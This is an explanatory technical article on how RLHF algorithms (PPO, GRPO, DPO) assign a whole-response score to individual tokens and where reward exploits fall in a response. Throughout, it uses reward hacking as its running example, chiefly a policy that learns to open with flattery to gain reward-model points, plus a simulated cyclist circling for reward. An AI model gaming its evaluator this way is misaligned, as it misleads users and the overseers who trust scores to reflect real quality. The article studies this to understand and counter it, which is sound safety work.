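# Token-level credit assignment in RLHF and where reward exploits are located

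## How a score for a whole response trains each token

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, after the model's initial training on web text. People judge an answer as a whole, but training adjusts the probability of every word in it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each word contributed. It matters for safety because models sometimes learn tricks that raise the score without improving the answer, and the remedy for a trick may depend on where in the answer it appears.

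### From a prompt to a score

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability is called a *policy*. In RLHF, the policy is the language model.

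Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?" One response is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Another begins with "What a thoughtful question!" and then gives the same advice word for word.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first fine-tune the model on about 10,000 example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Next, annotators see several responses to the same prompt and mark which they like better. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from this *preference data* to give any finished response a single number. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now called the *policy*, writes responses to about 31,000 other prompts, the reward model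 scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token and turns it into the score. Its training rests on a formula for the probability that an annotator prefers a chosen response $y_c$ to a rejected response $y_r$ for the prompt $x$:

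$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

$r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. The label also applies to the whole response, so if annotators slightly favored the flattering egg answer, the data doesn't record that the compliment was the reason.

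An *evaluator* is whatever produces the training score. It can be a learned reward model, a second language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks the answer against a known one. The program's output is called a *verifiable reward*.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out the formal version of this process. The *state* is the prompt plus all tokens written so far. The *action* is the next token. Moving to the next state involves no chance, since the new token simply joins the end of the text. For the egg question the opening state is the prompt alone, and the first action might be "Six" or "What". (Real vocabularies may split words further, but whole words will do here.)

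The learned score comes only with the token that ends the response, so it is a *sparse reward*. A *dense reward* would give feedback at many tokens or steps, as a process reward model does by scoring each step of a piece of reasoning. Usage varies a little. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls the ordinary RLHF score "dense", apparently because it is a graded number rather than a pass or fail, although it still arrives once per response.

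A second description of the same process treats the entire response as a single action that earns a single reward. Rafailov and colleagues point to a contradiction in how developers use both descriptions, fitting the reward model as though the response were one choice and then optimizing the policy token by token. The choice of description also determines whether to discount distant rewards. Reinforcement learning normally does, which would give the opening words of a long answer less credit than its closing words. Lambert sees no principled reason for that when the score applies to the complete text, and nearly all RLHF implementations leave discounting out.

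### The objective and the update

Training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $D$ is the collection of training prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from $D$ and responses $y$ that the policy writes, so the first term is the average score.

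The second term is the *KL penalty*. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the policy before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and large when the policy often writes text that is very unlikely under the reference model. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

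Unlike the score, the penalty breaks up by position. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) writes the divergence for a whole response as a sum of expected divergences, one for each next-token choice. In the common token-level setup, the reward at position $t$, with state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, is then

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

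Even "sparse" RLHF therefore has a number at every token, but the number at "boiling" measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that word. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) points out that the model receives no other feedback on intermediate tokens. Rafailov and colleagues write the penalty equivalently as a reward for tokens with high probability under the reference model, plus a bonus for keeping the policy's probabilities spread out.

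To improve the objective, the algorithm samples responses and nudges the parameters along the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely in its context. The *advantage* $A_t$ scales the step in that direction, raising the token's probability when it is positive and lowering it when it is negative.

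The score for a whole response reaches each token through the sum over tokens. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so a single score multiplying the logarithm multiplies every term. In the simplest version, $A_t$ is the score itself, the same at every position. Most implementations subtract a *baseline*, such as an average score, to make the updates less noisy. Suppose the policy answers the egg question four times, twice with the compliment and twice without, and the reward model gives 2 to the flattering answers and 1 to the plain ones. The average is 1.5, so every token in a flattering answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and every token in a plain answer gets −0.5, including "Six" and "cold", which appear in both.

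### What the main algorithms do with the score

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of classic RLHF, tries to give each token its own advantage instead of treating all tokens alike. It adds a *value head*, an output layer (usually on a separate copy of the model) that predicts the final score from an unfinished response. PPO computes each token's advantage by comparing these predictions with what follows. It also limits each update: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction, the algorithm stops pushing it further until the next batch. The drawback of PPO is its memory use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts four models that must run during training: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

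*Group-based methods* don't use the value head. They sample several responses to one prompt and compare the scores, as in the egg example. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average score of the *other* responses, which would give the flattering answers an advantage of about +0.67. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +1. In both methods, all tokens of a response share one advantage. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. But solutions to hard mathematics problems can exceed 30,000 tokens, and all of them would get the same advantage.

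The algorithms also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. According to Lambert, PPO subtracts it from each token's reward before computing advantages. RLOO sums it over the response and includes the total in the score, so all tokens share one penalty even though it is naturally a per-token quantity. GRPO usually keeps it as a separate per-token term.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the sampling. It works directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response $y$, minus the logarithm of the reference model's probability for it. DPO then minimizes

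$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big)$$

The loss falls as the policy, relative to the reference model, shifts probability from the rejected response toward the chosen one. Each logarithm is again a sum over tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues show that its terms can be read as rewards for individual tokens, although each pair of responses still has only one training label.

All of these methods were in use in 2025 and 2026, for somewhat different purposes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant choice for training reasoning models, where verifiable rewards are common, and names PPO as the main algorithm behind GPT-4 and Claude. The second claim is hard to check because the leading companies do not publish their full training recipes. DPO remains popular for preference training because it is simple, and Lambert recommends that most practitioners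 start with it. He also reports that many reasoning projects have switched off the KL penalty. Newer relatives of GRPO, such as GSPO and CISPO, change how the algorithm limits its updates but keep one advantage per response. Current reasoning training therefore usually gives every token in a response the same credit, while PPO uses a more elaborate method to assign credit token by token.

### Reward hacking

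Every evaluator is a proxy for what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^\star(x,y)$ for the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the score used in training. It describes *reward hacking* as what happens when optimization shifts probability toward responses that score high on $\tilde r$ while $r^\star$ gets worse. For the egg example, it is more useful to define reward hacking slightly more widely, as raising the training score without doing better at the intended task, because the compliment raises the score without changing the quality of the cooking advice.

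Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that has learned to flatter may get the extra point on every new prompt too, because the score measures the wrong thing. The KL penalty doesn't single out hacks either, since it penalizes all movement away from the reference model, whether the result is a useful correction or a compliment.

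An *exploit* is a particular behavior that hacks the reward. It is *localized* if it depends on a few identifiable tokens or steps, like the compliment, and *diffuse* if it consists of small changes across most of a response, such as a more confident tone or greater length. Wang and colleagues also classify hacks by "locus", but they mean the part of the training setup that the policy exploits (surface features of text, reasoning that nobody checks, the judge, or the surrounding software), not where the exploit occurs in the response.

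### Three meanings of "where is the exploit?"

The location of an exploit in a response can mean three things. It can mean the tokens that affect the evaluator's score. To find these, one edits a word or sentence, keeps the rest, and scores the response again. It can also mean the tokens that receive the advantage during training, which are given by the list of values $A_t$. Or it can mean the positions where the trained model differs from the original. To find these, one gives both models the same text up to some point and compares their probabilities for the next token.

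The answers can be far apart, as the flattering egg response shows. Suppose the extra point depends on a single adjective, "thoughtful", so that "What a common question!" would not get it.

GRPO applies the advantage to every token in the response, including "cold water". Under PPO with an accurate value head, much of the advantage may fall on "What", before the adjective appears. If the policy usually follows "What a" with praise, the predicted score rises as soon as that opening appears.

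The trained model may differ from the original mainly at that first word. The original nearly always began with "Six", and the trained model often begins with "What". After the compliment, both models may continue with the same advice at nearly the same probabilities, even though GRPO gave those later tokens just as much advantage. This is because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. Every continuation sampled after the compliment gets the same bonus, whether it begins with "Six" or "Boil". Raising the probability of one lowers the others, so on average the changes cancel. At the first position they do not cancel, because "What" tends to have a positive advantage and "Six" a negative one. Because the cancellation holds only on average, a finite sample leaves some noise. All positions also share the same parameters, so an update at one can change the probabilities at others.

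Conversely, training can change a model mostly at one token when the text that earns the higher score is several hundred tokens long. For example, if an evaluator favors long, heavily formatted answers, the trained model might differ from the original mostly at an opening "Here". Given that opening, both models would write the same ten tips for boiling eggs.

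## What the equations say about where credit goes

PPO's token-by-token advantages come from a short piece of algebra, and the same few lines also cover group-based methods, dense rewards and DPO.

### From predictions to advantages

Let $V(s_t)$ be the average final score over all the ways the policy might finish a response from state $s_t$, and let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the same average after the policy adds token $a_t$. The true advantage of the token is

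$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

A token's advantage is positive when the token leads to a better score than the policy's usual choice at that point. In text, adding a token leads to exactly one new state, so $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$, and the advantage is the change the token makes to the expected score. In *OPPO*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat this change as the ideal credit for a token and point out that the changes along a response add up to the final score minus the expected score at the start. If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the credits for the tokens in a correct solution add up to 0.8, however many tokens there are.

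PPO has no access to $V$, only to the value head's estimate $\hat V$. It starts from the *one-step error*

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount, which is 1 from here on. (The examples omit the KL term in $r_t$ to keep the numbers readable.) If the value head is accurate, $\delta_t$ equals the true advantage. If the value head is wrong, so is $\delta_t$.

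The alternative is to wait and see what happens. Looking $k$ tokens ahead gives the estimate

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t) = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1}$$

because the predictions in between cancel. A large $k$ depends less on the value head and more on the actual outcome, which also reflects the luck of every later token.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, were teaching simulated robots to walk, and they avoided choosing one $k$ by averaging over all of them. Their method, GAE, gives the $k$-step estimate a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k>l$, and the weights of those estimates sum to $\lambda^l$. So

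$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far each error is carried back to earlier tokens. At $\lambda=0$ a token gets only its own one-step error, while at $\lambda=1$ it gets the final score minus the value predicted just before that token. Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda=1$ gives the right gradient on average even if the value head is useless, but the estimate is noisy. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise but adds a systematic error when the predictions are wrong. In their robot tasks, values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

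### A five-token response

Suppose a response has five tokens and the third is an exploit. The evaluator gives 1 if the response contains the exploit and the last token doesn't spoil it, and 0 otherwise. The policy writes the exploit a quarter of the time, and the last token spoils it one time in five. The expected score is therefore 0.2 before the exploit is written and 0.8 just after. An accurate value head predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 before the five tokens.

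In a response that scores 1, the one-step errors are 0, 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.2. The final 0.2 arises because the score turned out to be 1 and the prediction was 0.8. A value head stuck at 0.2 throughout would produce the errors 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. These are the resulting advantages:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (exploit) | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate head, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
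| Accurate head, λ = 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Accurate head, λ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stuck head, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Stuck head, λ = 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Stuck head, λ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Group mean as baseline | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With an accurate value head and $\lambda=0$, the exploit stands out clearly. At $\lambda=0.95$, the tokens before the exploit get nearly as much advantage as the exploit does, and the tokens after it get little. The drop is therefore a better guide to the exploit's location than the high values, which also cover two earlier tokens that aren't part of it.

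With the stuck head, the cliff disappears, and at $\lambda=0.95$ the last token gets more credit than the exploit. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) derives a similar result algebraically: when the predictions are small compared with the final score, most tokens' advantages have the same sign as that score. How closely real value heads resemble the accurate head or the stuck one has to be measured.

The last row assumes that one response in a group of five succeeded, so the group mean is 0.2. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation of 0.4, giving an advantage of 2 at every token of the successful response and −0.5 at every token of the other four. The pattern is the same as for a stuck head at $\lambda=1$.

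$\lambda$ also weakens credit over distance, though five tokens are too few to show this. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an error keeps 36% of its strength 20 tokens back, but only 0.6% 100 tokens back. In a 500-token answer with a stuck value head, an exploit in the opening words would receive less than a billionth of the final error.

### Why uniform credit still favors the responsible token

Within one response, a uniform advantage contains no information about where the exploit is. Over many responses, though, the updates at tokens that don't affect the score cancel, as in the egg example. A short proof shows that this holds generally.

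Take any position $t$. Write $g_t$ for the policy-gradient factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, $R$ for the final score, and $b$ for a baseline that doesn't depend on the response. Uniform credit gives an average update of $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,g_t]$ at this position. Now average over everything the policy might write after token $t$. The score $R$ turns into $Q(s_t,a_t)$, since that is its definition. The baseline contributes nothing, because probabilities sum to one:

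$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

For the same reason, any other quantity that depends only on the state can replace $b$. Choosing $V(s_t)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,g_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)\,g_t\big]$$

The right-hand side is the update that perfect token-level credit would produce. If the choice of token at position $t$ does not affect the expected score, $Q$ equals $V$ and the average update is zero. The argument is a special case of a proposition that Schulman and colleagues prove for reinforcement learning in general.

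In the five-token example, a single logit (a raw network output that is converted into a probability) can represent the choice at token 3 between the exploit and a harmless word. Raising the logit makes the exploit more likely. For this logit, $g_3$ is 0.75 when the policy samples the exploit and −0.25 when it doesn't. With a baseline of 0.2, the average update is +0.15 per response. At token 2, the policy chooses at even odds between two interchangeable words. The average update there is zero, but a single response typically moves that choice's logit by about 0.2 in either direction. One response therefore gives very little information about which token deserves credit. Averaged over a hundred responses, the noise at token 2 shrinks to about 0.02, while the push toward the exploit is still 0.15.

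*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes the high variance of early policy-gradient training on language models to the shared return. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) sketches a proof that a token with no influence on the reward still gets nonzero updates, because its advantage varies with what other tokens earned. Multiplying the advantage at such tokens by a small factor $\varepsilon$ multiplies the mean squared size of these updates by $\varepsilon^2$. *Option-GRPO* (2026) calculates that the signal-to-noise ratio for a response with $K$ important positions among $T$ tokens is proportional to $K/\sqrt{T}$. At that rate, a response a hundred times longer with the same number of important tokens would have a ratio one-tenth as large. The ratio should still fall with length in real text,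 but the exact rate is doubtful because the calculation assumes that the noise at different positions is independent, which real text violates.

Li and colleagues instead describe the problem as a weakening of the signal at the responsible tokens by a factor of $k/T$, when $k$ of the $T$ tokens are responsible. This fairly describes those tokens' share of the total update. But the average update at a responsible token doesn't shrink as the response gets longer, because each token gets the full $R-b$, unless the loss divides by response length, as it does in some versions of GRPO.

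The proof assumes fresh samples from the current policy and no clipping. GRPO also departs slightly from the proof's assumptions, because the group mean includes the reward of the response being evaluated. If GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the only effect is to multiply the average update by $1-1/G$ for a group of size $G$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts and can slightly distort the update in small groups.

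Large errors in the value head are more serious. With the stuck head at $\lambda=0$, the exploit gets no credit in any response. A concentrated pattern of advantages can therefore stay wrong no matter how many responses are sampled, unlike a uniform pattern, which is right on average.

A spread-out training signal therefore doesn't imply a diffuse exploit. Suppose an evaluator rewarded a confident tone, with every word adding a hundredth of a point. The true advantages would be small and spread over the whole response, and averaging would produce many small changes instead of the one large change it produces in the compliment example. GRPO's list of advantages for a successful response could be the same in both cases. *S2T-RLHF* argues that pushing all tokens in one direction increases the risk of reward hacking, but its derivation shows only that the signs agree. An accurate token-level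 advantage would also reinforce the exploit, and with less noise.

### Credit for what a token makes likely

The first two tokens in the table had no effect on the score, so their advantages of 0.70 and 0.74 are leakage, which cancels over many samples. Other early tokens get credit that doesn't cancel, because a token's true advantage includes the effects of whatever the policy tends to write after it.

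The compliment in the egg answer, "What a thoughtful question!", can serve as the five tokens, with "thoughtful" again earning the point. In this example, the policy opens with "What" two times in seven and always follows it with "a". "Thoughtful" comes next seven times in eight, and no other opening leads to it. The policy still writes the exploit a quarter of the time overall, but an accurate value head now predicts 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, and at $\lambda=0$ the advantages are 0.5, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.2. "What" gets five times as much credit as "thoughtful", even though replacing "thoughtful" in the finished text would bring the score down to 0.

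Schulman and colleagues make the delay between a token and its reward explicit by splitting the token's advantage into its effects on the reward one step later, two steps later, and so on. With a sparse reward, the whole effect arrives at the end of the response, so credit for every early token is long delayed.

Advantages compare a token with what the policy usually writes, so they also change during training. If the policy learns to write "thoughtful" every time, the expected score is the same before and after the word, so the word's advantage is zero even though the score still depends on it completely. Advantages computed late in training can therefore fail to reveal an exploit that the policy has fully adopted.

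Li and colleagues express the same point in a formula. Each token multiplies the odds of success by some factor, and for small changes the credit is roughly $V(1-V)$ times the logarithm of that factor. In the original five-token example, the exploit moves the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, and receives a credit of 0.6. If the expected score had already been 0.96, the same factor would have produced a credit of less than 0.04. So a second compliment in an answer that already contains one gets very little credit, even if it would have worked just as well alone. To estimate the factor, Li and colleagues compare a token's probability with and without access to the correct answer. On 200 mathematics solutions from a small Qwen model, the credit was concentrated on fewer tokens than the logarithms of the factors were.

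### Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers who find the final score too sparse can add rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. They consider an extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the *potential* $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Adding such a reward is called *potential-based shaping*.

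Without discounting, the extra rewards summed over a response cancel except at the ends, which leaves $\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_1)$. The starting state is the prompt, so if the potential of every finished response is zero, each response to that prompt gains the same constant, $-\Phi(s_1)$. The ranking of responses and the best policy therefore stay the same, with or without a KL penalty. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, notes that the zero-potential condition is necessary when there is no discounting.

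The slides also give an example of what can happen with other kinds of extra reward. In 1998, two researchers training a simulated cyclist rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. With a potential, riding back would have subtracted as much reward as riding out had added. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the potential form is also necessary, in that any other extra reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the particular task.

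The potential doesn't have to be accurate to keep the best policy the same. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, objects to scoring partial responses with an ordinary reward model, because such a model is trained only on finished ones. This is a good reason to expect noisy rewards and slow learning, but the best policy would not change if training used the differences between successive partial scores and removed the remaining potential at the end.

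Schulman and colleagues show that potential-based shaping leaves every true advantage unchanged. (GAE is one example. It amounts to shaping with $\Phi = \hat V$ and then discounting the shaped rewards by $\lambda$.) If the evaluator gives a point for a compliment, the compliment still earns that point after shaping. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, including the learning of exploits, but it can't remove an exploit from the evaluator.

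Several RLHF methods claim this guarantee. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun et al., 2024) divides the final score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each token. *RED* (2024) derives token rewards from the reward model's output layer. Both papers present their methods as potential-based shaping, which requires the potential to be a function of the text so far. If the attention weights come from the finished response, an early token's share depends on words the policy writes later. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive at that token or afterward, so a later word could gain credit by drawing some of the score away from earlier words, even if the token rewards still add up to the original score.

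Most learned dense rewards don't meet the condition. A process reward model typically scores how good each step is by itself, rather than the change in quality from one step to the next. When the scores are positive, training on their sum can favor responses with more steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar observation about reward functions that language models write for other reinforcement learning tasks. Those functions often include terms, such as penalties for stagnation, that aren't guaranteed to have the potential form. A bonus for every step can encourage a policy to delay finishing. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate in this way, but it may still lead the policy to favor a worse route over a better one.

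Developers sometimes have good reason to use step scores that fail the condition. A developer who wants to penalize a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is trying to change which response is best, and potential-based shaping can't do that. But the step scores then become part of the target, so the policy can exploit their errors as well as those of the final score.

### The token rewards implicit in DPO

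Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO's token rewards from the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward, minus the KL cost, that any policy can obtain from state $s$ onward. The best policy takes the reference probabilities and tilts them toward tokens with better prospects:

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

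Subtracting $V^*(s_t)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side is DPO's implicit reward for the token. The right side is the true token reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. Summing over a response's tokens cancels every $V^*$ except the one at the prompt. That one also cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the DPO loss.

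If the true reward comes only at the end, the implicit reward at every earlier token is $V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$. This has the same form as PPO's one-step error, but uses the value of the best policy instead of the current one. For the first five-token example with $\beta=0.5$, the implicit rewards in a successful response are 0, 0, 0.49, 0 and 0.09. The best policy writes the exploit 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the reference model, and gets the last token right 97% of the time, compared with 80%. The two match exactly at the other three positions, so a single score for the whole response doesn't require changing the model at every token.

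A model trained with DPO only approximates this best policy. As evidence that such a model does assign credit, Rafailov and colleagues give an example. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered words. The researchers describe this as an early qualitative sign and call for a larger study.

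Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the sum of the token rewards, and many ways of dividing that sum fit the same label. Labels for every possible response would remove the ambiguity, because the probabilities of complete texts determine the probability of each next token. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the division can follow formatting or other accidental features of the preferred ones. On ProcessBench, a test of locating errors in reasoning, DPO's implicit rewards reached an average F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs to 100) of 27.8 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Training the same kind of log ratio to predict the outcome from every partial response raised the score to 39.1.

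A token with a mildly negative implicit reward isn't necessarily a bad one. The implicit reward at a position, averaged over tokens sampled from the reference model, is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so this average is negative wherever the trained model differs from the reference model.

Implicit token rewards can also be exploited. Rafailov and colleagues searched for summaries with a high total reward by keeping several candidate texts at each step. Keeping five candidates improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell.

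### Does GRPO contain a process reward?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, challenge the usual description of GRPO's credit assignment as uniform. They note that responses in a group often begin with the same words. When three responses share an opening, GRPO updates that opening three times, each with a different advantage. The state and the token are the same each time, so the updates differ only in their advantages and add up to three updates with the average advantage.

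They prove that this makes GRPO equivalent to training with a process reward model. A "step" is a stretch of text that a particular subset of the group shares, and its reward is the average final score of the responses in that subset. The proof only regroups the terms of a sum, but it assumes that the loss weights every token in the group equally, which the original GRPO loss does not do. It also assumes that the algorithm makes only one update per batch, so that clipping never takes effect.

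Shared openings are very common. While training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, Sullivan and Koller found that only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no overlap, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had some. One shared first token was enough to count as overlap. The proportion of each response that overlapped with another grew considerably during training as the policy became more predictable.

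The hidden process reward compares the average score after a token with the average for the whole group, whereas PPO's one-step error compares it with the average just before the token. In the first five-token example, a group large enough for many responses to share every prefix would give hidden advantages of 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, before division by the standard deviation. The tokens before the exploit no longer get undeserved credit, but the token right after it still does. An accurate value head at $\lambda=1$ has the opposite fault, since it gives 0.8 to every token up to and including the exploit and 0.2 to each token after it.

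GRPO updates a shared opening once for each response that contains it, which Sullivan and Koller regard as a flaw. In their example, three of six responses share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so its advantage is −0.22. GRPO therefore lowers its probability three times, even though it leads to the best response in the group. Sullivan and Koller's fix divides each token's update by the number of responses that share it. They tested this on a small game in which GPT-2 chose left or right four times. One path earned 1, the other paths with the same first move earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. Near the end of training, standard GRPO took the best path 0% of the time and the modified version 75%, averaged over five runs. In five other settings the gap was between 17 and 38 percentage points.

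The threefold weight is still correct for the policy gradient, which should weight an opening by how often the policy writes it. An opening that usually ends badly does lower the current policy's expected score. Dividing by the count removes this weighting but increases exploration.

For exploits, the main limitation is that the hidden process reward exists only where responses overlap. A compliment at the start of an answer is likely to appear in several responses of a group, so GRPO can compare that opening directly with others. By the four-hundredth token of a long solution, the responses have usually diverged, and each token gets the plain score of its own response. GRPO can then distinguish an exploit from the tokens around it only by averaging over many groups.

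## How accurate value heads are when checked against sampled outcomes

In the five-token example, PPO's advantages picked out the exploit when the value head was accurate and missed it when the head was stuck. The state of a language model is just text, so researchers can check which case real training resembles by cutting a response off partway, letting the policy finish it many times, and averaging the scores. The average estimates $V(s_t)$, the number the value head should predict.

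The estimate also has sampling error. With a pass-or-fail score and a true success rate of $p$, the average of $n$ continuations has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p=0.5$, this is 0.03 for 256 continuations, 0.11 for 20 and 0.17 for 9.

### The VinePPO measurements

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion). They trained each with PPO on MATH, which contains competition problems, and on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. A correct final answer scored 1 and anything else 0, and responses could run to 1,024 tokens. The researchers divided solutions into steps of about a line or a clause and sampled 256 continuations from each step. Their main figures come from DeepSeekMath on MATH.

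The value head made large errors in both directions. It often gave high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to states from which it nearly always did. Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of the sampled average. The head's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training, while averages of a few fresh continuations stayed between 70% and 90%. An average of nine continuations, the default, is always a multiple of one-ninth, so it can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The high accuracy of these averages therefore suggests that success or failure was already close to certain in most states, yet even at its best the head was off by more than 0.05 in about a third of all states.

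Credit assignment depends more on whether the head ranks better steps above worse ones. The researchers sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the head gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected from random guessing. The steps did differ in value, since the averages of sampled outcomes identified the best one with high accuracy.

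The head's errors also grew toward the end of the response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the head can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more.

*Explained variance*, the usual check on a value head, did not reveal these problems. It measures the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A head can score that high just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the policy's success rate averages 0.9 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half, and that the true value varies within responses with a standard deviation of 0.15. A head that predicts only each problem's average success rate would explain 88% of the variance but assign no credit within any response.

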